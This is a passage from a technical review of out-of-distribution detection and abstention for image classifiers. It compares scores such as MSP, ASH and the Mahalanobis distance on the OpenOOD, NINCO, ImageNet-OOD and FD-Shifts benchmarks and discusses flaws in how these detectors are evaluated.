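| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method wins. ASH leads the post-hoc scores in both ImageNet-1K groups, but on CIFAR-10 it is about 12 points worse than MSP. KNN leads on CIFAR-10 near-OOD but is five points below MSP on ImageNet-1K near-OOD. Six different post-hoc scores come first across the eight combinations of dataset and group.

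MSP is much harder to beat on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. On near-OOD images, only four of the other 19 post-hoc scores do better than MSP for CIFAR-10, and only one does for ImageNet-200, which is MSP with a temperature fitted to make the softmax values more accurate. On ImageNet-1K far-OOD, 14 of 18 do better, and ASH leads MSP by more than ten points. Most of the progress since 2016 has therefore been on images that are easier to tell from the training classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers mainly used far-OOD sets to design and test their methods.

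Gains reported in a detector's original paper may not carry over to OpenOOD. The ODIN paper reported a large gain over MSP on CIFAR-10, but on OpenOOD ODIN does worse than MSP in both CIFAR-10 groups. The two evaluations differ in their networks and OOD images as well as their tuning, so the comparison cannot show how much of the original gain came from tuning on the test collections.

Small gaps in the table mean little. Energy trails MSP by 0.45 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, but energy's results have a standard deviation of 0.46 points across the three training runs. The ImageNet-1K results come from only one network, so they have no such estimate. ASH's 0.8-point lead over ReAct on near-OOD images there might not hold with a different network.

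### Why the order changes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a winner partly to the inconsistent tests on which researchers developed their methods. There is also a mathematical limit. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that no change to a score can improve AUROC for every possible choice of ID and OOD data. Suppose the old score ranks input x above input y and the new one reverses them. If the ID data consisted only of x and the OOD data only of y, the old score would have an AUROC of 100% and the new one 0%. A change that never reverses or ties a pair leaves AUROC the same, unless it breaks ties in the old score. The theorem still allows one score to be best on every dataset that matters in practice, but only experiments can show whether such a score exists.

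A more specific cause is the length of the feature vector, which seems to be mostly noise on CIFAR-10 but a useful signal on ImageNet-200. Park, Jung and colleagues scaled every feature vector to length one before computing several existing scores (*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). ReAct's average AUROC over all the OOD sets rose from 89.3% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 88.1% to 62.3% on ImageNet-200. This pattern fits the results for KNN, which discards length and does best on CIFAR-10, and for ASH, which depends on the size of the activations and does best on ImageNet. Length is only part of the explanation, since KNN also reaches 93.2% on ImageNet-200 far-OOD.

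The results also depend on the network. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1K tests with two vision transformers, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches. The transformers classify about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but they were no better overall at OOD detection. ASH and ReAct, the two best methods on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts a general background distance worked far better on the transformers than on the ResNet.

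Even among older convolutional networks, the ranking of detectors depends on the network. Park and colleagues tested four such networks on ImageNet-1K. ASH averaged 88.9% with ResNeXt, compared with 82.0% for MSP, but 78.2% with RegNet, where MSP averaged 88.1%. A designer who chose ASH from the OpenOOD table and used it with a RegNet would therefore get worse results than with the MSP baseline.

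### Changing how the network learns

Some of the 40 methods alter the training images. AugMix blends each training image with distorted copies of itself. On ImageNet-1K near-OOD, it raised MSP from 76.0% to 77.5% and ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best near-OOD result on that dataset in the 2024 paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on incidental patterns that OOD images may share. AugMix also raised the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%, which helps any abstaining system, regardless of which score it uses. Altering the training images doesn't always improve detection, though. RegMixup, which trains on blends of different images, raised MSP slightly on ImageNet-200 near-OOD but lowered ASH by three points.

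Other methods change the training objective. On CIFAR-10, training the network to predict how far an image has been rotated gave 92.7% on near-OOD and 96.6% on far-OOD, better than any post-hoc score. On the two ImageNet datasets, such methods had no general advantage. Most of them lowered accuracy by less than a point, but one method that trains on unlabelled outliers cut accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86% to 68%. A system that used it would have many more errors to catch even on familiar images.

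Outlier exposure helped most when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. For CIFAR, the benchmark supplies training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, which look much like Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached 88.3% on near-OOD, eight points above MSP from an ordinary network. On far-OOD it reached 81.4%, less than KNN achieved without outliers. On ImageNet-200 far-OOD it fell slightly below MSP. Zhang and colleagues did not run outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K because they could not easily find outliers that shared no classes with the test sets.

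Pre-training on far more data looked promising. Zhang and colleagues froze DINOv2, which learned its features from a very large collection of unlabelled images, and trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K. The resulting network beat an ordinary network of the same design in accuracy and in every OOD comparison. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, improved far-OOD detection but gave mixed results on near-OOD. The pre-training data for such networks may well have included the supposedly new classes, so the test images are less clearly unfamiliar to them.

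### Accepting familiar classes in unfamiliar styles

The tests described so far use only ID images from the same source as the training data. Full-spectrum detection adds covariate-shifted images of known classes, which the detector must accept while still rejecting new classes. For example, if cats are a known class and aeroplanes are not, the detector should accept a blurred cat and reject an aeroplane.

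Zhang and colleagues ran this test with ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, adding images from three collections. ImageNet-C contains images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, and the benchmark samples 10,000 of them. ImageNet-R shows known classes in other styles. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs gathered separately from the originals.

Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points for most methods. The table compares three scores on the same network. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the network, and SHE compares features with a stored pattern for each class.

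| Score | Standard test, near / far | Full-spectrum test, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 60.8 / 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 / 90.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 / 90.9 | 61.2 / 83.0 |

MSP had the best near-OOD result of the three in the standard test and the worst in the full-spectrum test. MOS, a training method that first sorts classes into groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. SHE on a network trained with AugMix had the best full-spectrum near-OOD result, at 69.7%.

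The same paper formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. Read literally, that would include a set of heavily blurred cat photographs when the training photographs are all sharp. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat shifted images of known classes as ID, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and because a system that abstains on blurred dogs loses the benefit of a classifier that can recognise them.

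The second reason depends on the classifier being right. In the full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K, the ordinary network classifies 54% of the combined ID images correctly, compared with 76% in the standard test. Its accuracy on the shifted images alone must be lower still, so a detector that accepts all of them, as the test requires, also accepts many wrong answers. Some of MSP's 15-point fall may come from low confidence on images the network misclassified, but the published results do not report those images separately.

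### The order in 2026

Zhang and colleagues also set up an online leaderboard for new entries, and later papers include their own comparisons on the same test sets. Wang and Xiao's November 2026 paper has one of the widest, covering 18 scores, 16 of which they ran on all four datasets. They ranked the scores by AUROC in each of the eight combinations of dataset and group, then averaged the ranks. The best and worst ranks below follow from their AUROC figures.

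| Score | Mean rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRef | 4.0 | 1 (three combinations) | 13 (CIFAR-100 near) |
| Centroid–MSP | 5.8 | 3 (ImageNet-200 far) | 9 (ImageNet-1K near) |
| CTM | 6.0 | 2 (CIFAR-10 near) | 12 (ImageNet-1K near) |
| Scale | 6.0 | 1 (ImageNet-1K near and far) | 14 (CIFAR-10 near and far) |
| ASH | 10.4 | 3 (ImageNet-1K near and far) | 18 (CIFAR-10 near) |
| MSP | 11.3 | 5 (ImageNet-200 near) | 16 (CIFAR-100 far) |

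CTM measures the angle between an input's features and the nearest class average, and centroid–MSP mixes a similar measure with MSP. CADRef also compares features class by class, and Scale enlarges the activations by an amount that depends on the input. The new leaders are better than those of 2024 on average, but their rankings change from one benchmark to another. Scale reaches 81.4% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD and 96.5% on far-OOD, both the highest in the comparison, but it is more than five points worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 near-OOD. CADRef ranks first overall but is slightly worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 near-OOD.

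A mean rank also doesn't show how far apart the methods score or how their ranks differ between near-OOD and far-OOD images. MSP's average rank is 8 on the near-OOD groups and 14.5 on the far-OOD groups. When Wang and Xiao replaced the ResNet-50 with a DenseNet-121, CADRef's lead over MSP on ImageNet-1K near-OOD shrank from 3.6 points to 0.8.

Wang and Xiao note that OpenOOD's evaluation code treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the percentage of ID images rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, MSP rejects 48% of ID images and energy rejects 61%, although their AUROCs are less than half a point apart.

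Two other 2026 papers show how much results depend on tuning. Park and colleagues propose FOLD, which measures how sharply the energy function curves as the features change, after partly removing differences in feature length. Combined with ReAct's cap on activations, it averages 87.9% over the four datasets, compared with 86.3% for ReAct alone, the best earlier score in their table. But for each dataset, they use OpenOOD's validation outliers to choose how much of the length difference to remove. The best setting is near full removal for CIFAR and about a fifth of that for ImageNet.

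FOLD can also be tuned with only ID images, by hiding the logit of the correct class to imitate an unknown class. All three variants then average about 86.2%, and FOLD loses its lead over ReAct. The comparison is slightly unfair to FOLD, because ReAct's figure comes from a protocol that tunes on validation outliers. Still, the ID-only version matches the situation of a designer who has no sample of future outliers.

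Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Shadows*, train a second network to match how a first one ranks all the classes, including the unlikely ones. With the energy score, this cut the share of CIFAR-10 images rejected when 95% of the unfamiliar images are detected, from 61% to 31% on near-OOD and from 42% to 19% on far-OOD. (They define the metric the other way round, but their figures for the ordinary network match Wang and Xiao's.) The method helped less elsewhere. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD the share fell from 60% to 53%, and on CIFAR-100 near-OOD it rose slightly. They too tuned on the validation outliers, and they did not test ImageNet-1K, where training methods had shown no general advantage in 2024.

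Wang and Xiao give an example of tuning that fails to transfer. They built a procedure that moves each input's features towards the nearest class before scoring, and chose the number of steps on ImageNet-1K. On held-out images from that benchmark, AUROC rose from 71.8% to 72.9%. With the same settings, AUROC fell in all nine runs on the other three datasets.

### What a perfect abstention score would get

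OpenOOD counts every ID image as one that the detector should accept, including those that the classifier gets wrong. On ImageNet-1K the ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.8% of the ID images. AUROC for OOD detection is therefore a weighted average of two probabilities:

AUROC = 0.762 × P(a correct prediction outranks an OOD image) + 0.238 × P(an ID error outranks an OOD image)

A perfect abstention score would rank every correct prediction above every ID error and every OOD image. The first probability would then be 1, while the second could be anything from 0 to 1. This is because a system should abstain on both ID errors and OOD images, and their order doesn't affect how well it abstains. The AUROC of a perfect abstention score could therefore be anywhere from 76.2% to 100%. An AUROC at the lower end would be level with MSP's on near-OOD images and two points below ASH's. In the full-spectrum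 test, where the network is right on 54% of the ID images, the range starts at 54%.

To reach 100%, a detector must score every misclassified ID image above every OOD image. A detector may therefore do better on OpenOOD partly because it gives higher scores to images the classifier gets wrong, which is a disadvantage when the same score is used to decide whether to answer.

The rejection figures have the same problem. If a perfect abstention score ranked ID errors below all the OOD images, a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD images would also reject the 23.8% of ID images that the classifier gets wrong. OpenOOD would count those rejections as false alarms. Denipitiyage and colleagues say that even the best detectors on the benchmark flag about 30% of ID images as OOD, but the standard OpenOOD results do not show how many of those images the classifier had labelled correctly.

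## NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and the objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Some of the OOD sets behind OpenOOD's ImageNet results contain many images that do not show an unfamiliar class, though the results treat every image as if it did. Two research groups built cleaner test sets in 2023, and on one of them most of the newer scores' lead over MSP disappeared. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no test set or scoring formula will solve the problem, because training a classifier only on known classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

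### Known classes inside the OOD sets

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein drew 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and checked them for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They left unclear images out of the count.

| OOD set | Images showing a known class | Place in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | Not used |
| Species | 57.0% | Not used |
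| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Near-OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | Far-OOD |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | Not used |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Far-OOD |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Other images, such as one of a table knife next to a plate, belong to a new class but also include a known object.

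Accepting the photograph of the knife and plate counts as a false positive. Even a detector that perfectly separated images with known objects from images without them would have an FPR95 of about 40% on SSB-hard, because it would accept about 95% of the contaminated images.

Contamination can also make a better classifier look worse. One OOD photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence that the detector accepted the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

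When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples, FPR95 fell sharply, especially for the better detector. On Species, it fell by 33 points for the Mahalanobis distance and by 26 points for MSP.

### NINCO

The same paper introduces NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which covers 64 classes and is one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves and discarded any in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible. They also read the class names strictly. ImageNet's orangutan class lists both the scientific name of the Bornean species and the plain word "orangutan", so they did not count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD.

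Some rankings on NINCO differ from those on the older sets. With one pretrained vision transformer, ViM performed best on the older sets, while the Mahalanobis distance performed best on NINCO. Relative Mahalanobis, a variant that subtracts a general background distance, rose from sixth place to second. Contamination in the older sets could explain these differences, but so could NINCO's different classes.

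This transformer with the Mahalanobis distance was the best combination in the study, with an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes. The rate varied widely between classes. The detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which are easy to confuse with ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble ImageNet's bagels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, which a camera might produce if something covered the lens. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image, while MSP rejected them all. A designer who chose a score by its NINCO average alone could build a system that classifies black images instead of rejecting them.

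### ImageNet-OOD

NINCO's images come mostly from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from the training images in style as well as class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove the difference in style by taking the OOD images for *ImageNet-OOD* from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from.

ImageNet-OOD excludes the known classes and any broader or narrower category of a known class. It also excludes all living things, because ImageNet's hierarchy handles them inconsistently. For instance, "herbivore" includes cattle but is not listed as a parent of the cattle class. Twenty hours of manual selection then kept only classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by sight, which ruled out pairs like viola and violin. A final six-hour review removed mislabelled images and left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

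The table gives average AUROC in per cent over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the detector must separate correct predictions from both ID errors and new-class images.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, counting ID errors as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
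| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beats MSP by more than 0.9 points. In the last column, MSP beats every other score.

The maximum logit is 0.7 points better than MSP in the middle column and 2.8 points worse in the last. Yang and colleagues compared how the two scores rank each group of images and found almost no difference on the new classes. The maximum logit does better at OOD detection because it gives higher scores to misclassified ID images.

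OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD contain different classes, so the shrinking lead does not by itself prove that the newer scores were responding to style. Other tests by Yang and colleagues support that explanation. The researchers used a separate network to measure similarity to the training images, then compared equally similar subsets of ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected the change of style more easily than the change of class.

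They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that all the scores had ranked above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. The classifier still labelled it correctly, with 98% confidence. MSP ranked the zoomed-in photograph above 95% of those images, but ViM ranked it above only 62%. A system using ViM would be more likely to withhold this correct answer.

Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and the near-tie between scores may not extend to others. With the largest DINOv2 model, Li and colleagues report an FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD of 56% for MSP and 45% for the maximum logit. ImageNet-OOD also excludes living things, so it has no cases like the fur seal, although many of ImageNet's classes are animals.

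A newer test set takes its OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 mislabelled validation images that show none of the 1,000 classes. They tested 21 scores on EVA-02, a large pretrained transformer. The best FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% on the new set.

Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that the older sets may still contain covariate shift that detectors can exploit. But their own images were also unusually hard, since human labellers had already mistaken them for known classes. More than half show a close relative of the originally labelled class, such as a different breed or a similar species.

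### The argument of Li and colleagues

Even a perfectly clean test set would not answer the objection of Li and colleagues, which concerns what a classifier learns. Their argument has four steps:

1. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes from one another. Training gives it no reason to learn features that separate those classes from anything else.
2. Feature scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features, but an unfamiliar input can have familiar features.
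3. Logit scores measure doubt about which known label is right. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can fit a known label very well.
4. Neither distance nor doubt is the probability that an input comes from another distribution, so refining these scores will always leave some errors.

### Evidence from the features

Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it got 95% of test images right. They then tested it on images of dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

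To estimate the best possible result on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on other images from the same sets. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no sample of the OOD images it will receive. With features from the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 95%.

Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible. That is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, though the difference may be small in practice. When Lee and Kang (2026) ran a similar test on OpenOOD's ImageNet sets in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, a small neural network reached 99.1% and a linear classifier reached 98.9%.

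Ordinary feature scores do much worse than the oracle, partly because they give weight to unhelpful directions in feature space. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose how many principal directions to keep, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points on average. But with one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

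Lee and Kang measured how much of an oracle's advantage remains on a new OOD set. They fitted a linear classifier either on half of the OOD set used for testing or on all the other OOD sets, and compared the results with a score computed without any OOD data. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

| OOD data used for fitting | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Other images from the same OOD set | 98.9 | 94.5 |
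| The other OOD sets only | 91.7 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, only about a quarter of the gain remained. On CIFAR-100, the fitted classifier did worse on a new OOD set than the score that used no OOD data. These results support the claim that the useful directions depend on the OOD data. They also show that much of the oracle's success comes from recognising one particular dataset, so the gap between a real detector and the oracle overstates how much a better general-purpose detector could gain.

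### Evidence from the logits

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so more than one label may be right. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are much less certain about these images than about other in-distribution images. In their comparison, the logit scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Networks can also fail in the opposite way, by being confident on unfamiliar images. When a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, it was about as confident as when it labelled real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three OOD sets, the FPR95 of MSP averaged 66.5%, and the other logit scores also averaged above 60%.

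Some of this evidence has the contamination problem described by Bitterwolf and colleagues. One of the three OOD sets is Textures, and Li and colleagues report that logit scores do not separate its "striped" class from ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that images in this class often show a zebra, an ImageNet class, so some of the models' confidence on them may be justified. The general finding does not depend on Textures, though, since MSP's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD alone ranges from 56% with the largest DINOv2 model to 83% with a ResNet-18.

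### Remedies that Li and colleagues reject

Outlier exposure improved detection of most new-class sets in the CIFAR-10 test, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. The training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of unusual images, including ones it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

Adding an "anything else" class worked only for test images that resembled the training outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines and keyboards. (The similarity measure used the class names, which may explain why a mouse counts as close to a keyboard.)

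They also consider generative models, which estimate the probability density p(x) of ID inputs and flag inputs where it is low. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine.

In their one-dimensional example, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that fits the ID data perfectly gives 2 and −2 the same density, although an OOD value is far more likely to be near 2 than near −2. Its AUROC is about 85.5%. A model with its mean placed far below 0 fits the ID data poorly, but its AUROC is about 92.1% because it ranks inputs from low to high values, which is the best possible order here.

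If the OOD mean were −2, the badly fitting model would rank almost every pair in the wrong order. The example is therefore also a problem for the methods Li and colleagues recommend, which estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. No method can estimate that probability without some assumption about the other distribution, so part of the error they attribute to classifiers comes from the task itself.

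### How much pretraining helps

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. This follows from their argument, since a network trained to distinguish more classes should have more useful features. NINCO directly compares networks trained only on ImageNet-1K with versions pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives FPR95 averaged over NINCO's classes, without and with pretraining.

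| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 69.5% → 51.9% | 60.0% → 27.5% |
| BiT | 78.8% → 67.8% | 83.5% → 50.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7% → 47.2% | 65.8% → 49.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 69.9% → 51.1% | 63.9% → 62.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3% → 50.7% | 62.5% → 62.9% |

MSP improved by 11 to 19 points on all five networks. The Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 30 points on two of them but hardly changed on two others, so pretraining on a larger dataset does not always produce features that suit a distance score.

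Pretraining data may include some of the classes that a benchmark treats as new. All ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues report a jump in AUROC on the benchmark for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Only some of NINCO's classes overlap with ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these classes with the others and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped, so familiarity with the test classes probably doesn't fully explain the benefit.

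The benefit also depends on what is new about the input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) covers eight specialised classification tasks, each limited to one kind of image. On these tasks, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained network's features accepted only 1% of images from outside the task's domain, but 81% of images from new classes within it.

Vision-language models such as CLIP can compare an image with any class name, so Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight such models extra names for classes outside ImageNet-1K and flagged images that matched those names better than the known ones. Without extra names, the best logit scores had an average FPR95 of 77.8% on their test set. Adding names that a language model generated as close relatives of each known class lowered it to 58.6%, and adding the correct names of the OOD classes lowered it to 13.8%.

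The features of these models therefore contain most of the information needed to reject the images, but the detector lacks a list of the right alternatives. The generated names recover part of the difference without any OOD images, so guessing likely unknowns in advance helps somewhat.

### An independent measurement of the gap

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) began with an audit of a document benchmark and independently found a similar gap between detectors and an oracle. Across 19 test settings with images, documents and other text, the oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples, separated them from ID inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. No detector fitted only on ID data closed the gap. However, Lee and Kang's results show that a classifier can separate one known OOD set from ID data without having learned to recognise novelty in general.

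Balachandran adds that some apparent failures come from mistakes in building the test. In one document benchmark, memos were the "OOD" class, but they were also in the network's training data and the detector's ID data. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance, and rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network. That error was fixable, unlike the ones Li and colleagues describe.

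### The objection applied to abstention

The complaint about ambiguous ID images is much weaker when the aim is to abstain well. If a photograph could be either of two known classes, the classifier has a high chance of being wrong, and referring the image to a person may be the right decision. The exception is when either label would be acceptable, as in a photograph that shows both a plate and a burrito, both ImageNet classes. The softmax probability is then split between two good answers, and abstaining withholds an answer that would have been acceptable.

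Confident predictions on unfamiliar images harm abstention as much as they harm OOD detection. If a network labels dogs as trucks with the same confidence it gives real trucks, no MSP threshold will reject the dogs and keep the trucks.

How much this matters depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a ResNet-50 with MSP receives 1,000 images, 50 of them from new classes. At the 77% FPR95 that Li and colleagues report for this network on ImageNet-OOD, the system would answer on about 39 of the 50 and reject about 48 of the 950 familiar images. If the network mislabels 23.8% of familiar images, as the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD does, it makes about 226 errors on them. Even if every rejected familiar image were one of these errors, the system would still answer wrongly on at least 178. At these rates, new classes would have to make up about a fifth of all inputs before they could cause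 as many silent failures as familiar images do.

A designer with this classifier would want a much higher threshold than the one that accepts 95% of familiar images. Raising the threshold would reject many of the ordinary errors, since those tend to have low MSP. The new-class images still accepted would be the ones the network labels most confidently, and they could make up a growing share of the silent failures as the threshold rose.

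## FD-Shifts: ranking scores by the errors they catch

An abstaining system needs a score that is low when the classifier is wrong, whether the cause is an unfamiliar class, a blurred photograph or an ordinary mistake. FD-Shifts, the benchmark Jaeger and colleagues introduced in 2022, covers all three causes and labels each prediction as right or wrong. No newer score in their study beat MSP across all three.

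### Three faults in earlier evaluations

Jaeger and colleagues found three faults in how researchers had been comparing scores. One is that misclassification studies compared methods by AUROC, measured on each classifier's own errors, even though some methods change the classifier as well as the score. Averaging over Monte Carlo dropout passes, for instance, changes which predictions are wrong. A method could therefore improve its AUROC by causing extra errors that were easy to spot.

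On CIFAR-100, for example, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than MSP averaged over dropout passes (88.9% against 87.5%), but its classifier was less accurate (73.3% against 75.5%). AURC depends on both ranking and accuracy, and it was lower (better) for dropout, at 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet.

The second fault is that each line of research covered few causes of error. Misclassification studies used ID images almost exclusively, and OOD studies used images from new classes. Robustness researchers, who study how well a classifier's accuracy holds up after a shift, had already built many datasets with covariate shifts, but hardly anyone had used them to test confidence scores.

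The third fault is the outlier label. Many OOD papers gave catching a classifier's mistakes as their purpose and then measured something else.

Jaeger and colleagues' proposed remedy is to report AURC, computed from the failure label, for every method and every kind of shift. They multiply it by 1,000, so a value of 62.3 means that, averaged over all coverages, 6.23% of the system's answers are wrong. The AURC figures below use this scale.

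### The test sets

FD-Shifts has six training datasets. Each has an ID test set, and most have several shifted ones.

| Training data | Covariate shifts | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals in camera traps) | Other camera locations | Held-out species |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | Other hospitals | None |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes) | Unseen varieties of each class | None |
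| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images; unseen varieties | CIFAR-10, house numbers, Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | CIFAR-100, house numbers, Tiny ImageNet |
| SVHN (house numbers) | None | Held-out digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |

The study uses "sub-class shift" for both unseen varieties of a known class and known classes from a new source, such as another hospital. It treats Tiny ImageNet as far from CIFAR, but OpenOOD treats it as near, so "far" results from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

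Jaeger and colleagues trained convolutional networks (CNNs) of different sizes, from a small one for house numbers to a ResNet-50 for the three larger datasets. They repeated the tests with a pretrained vision transformer. The scores included MSP, entropy, the maximum logit, dropout versions of all three, and ConfidNet. Two others came from methods that train the classifier differently. DeepGamblers adds an output for abstaining, and DeVries and Taylor's method adds one for confidence. They tested the Mahalanobis distance only on the transformer.

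In the new-class tests, the study leaves out every ID image that the classifier gets wrong. If these images counted as ones to accept, as they do in the OOD benchmarks, the test would reward a score for accepting errors. Counting them as failures would suit abstention, but a score could then do well by catching ordinary mistakes in a test meant to isolate new classes.

Removing ID errors changes the rankings considerably. When the new classes are held-out iWildCam species, DeepGamblers' score ranks first of twelve by AUROC under the usual OOD rules, but eighth after the removal. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the new classes, MSP moves from seventh to second. But the removal also means that no FD-Shifts test contains both ID errors and new classes, although a deployed system would encounter both. The ImageNet-OOD comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which MSP came first,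 included both.

### How MSP compares with the other scores

The table gives AURC for four scores on the CNNs. "Dropout MSP" is MSP averaged over dropout passes.

| Test | MSP | Dropout MSP | Maximum logit | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ID | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 |
| iWildCam, other locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 144 |
| CAMELYON, ID | 10.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| CAMELYON, other hospitals | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 |
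| CIFAR-10, ID | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 94.0 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10, new classes from CIFAR-100 | 226 | 226 | 221 | 224 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 429 | 438 | 421 | 427 |

The networks used with these scores misclassify 23% to 24% of ID iWildCam images. Abstention lowers the average error rate among answers to 6.2% with MSP, 9.0% with the maximum logit and 14.3% with ConfidNet. Since the networks are about equally accurate, nearly all of the difference comes from how well the scores rank errors.

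ConfidNet may have done poorly partly because its second network made only 8 passes through the iWildCam training data, compared with 220 for CIFAR. But on ID tissue slides, four passes were enough for ConfidNet to reach an AURC half that of MSP. An advantage on ID data can disappear after a shift. DeepGamblers' score had the lowest AURC on the ID slides, at 4.1, but on slides from other hospitals its AURC rose to 218, much worse than MSP's 143.

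Scores designed for OOD detection do best on new classes, especially far ones. Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage disappears on near classes, with one exception, but the Mahalanobis distance does better in their results than this suggests. On the transformer, it ranks first in three of the four near tests. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the new classes, its AURC is 185, against 192 for MSP. It comes last in the fourth, on held-out iWildCam species, at 360 against 267. It is also much worse than MSP at catching ordinary errors on iWildCam, at 188 against 86.

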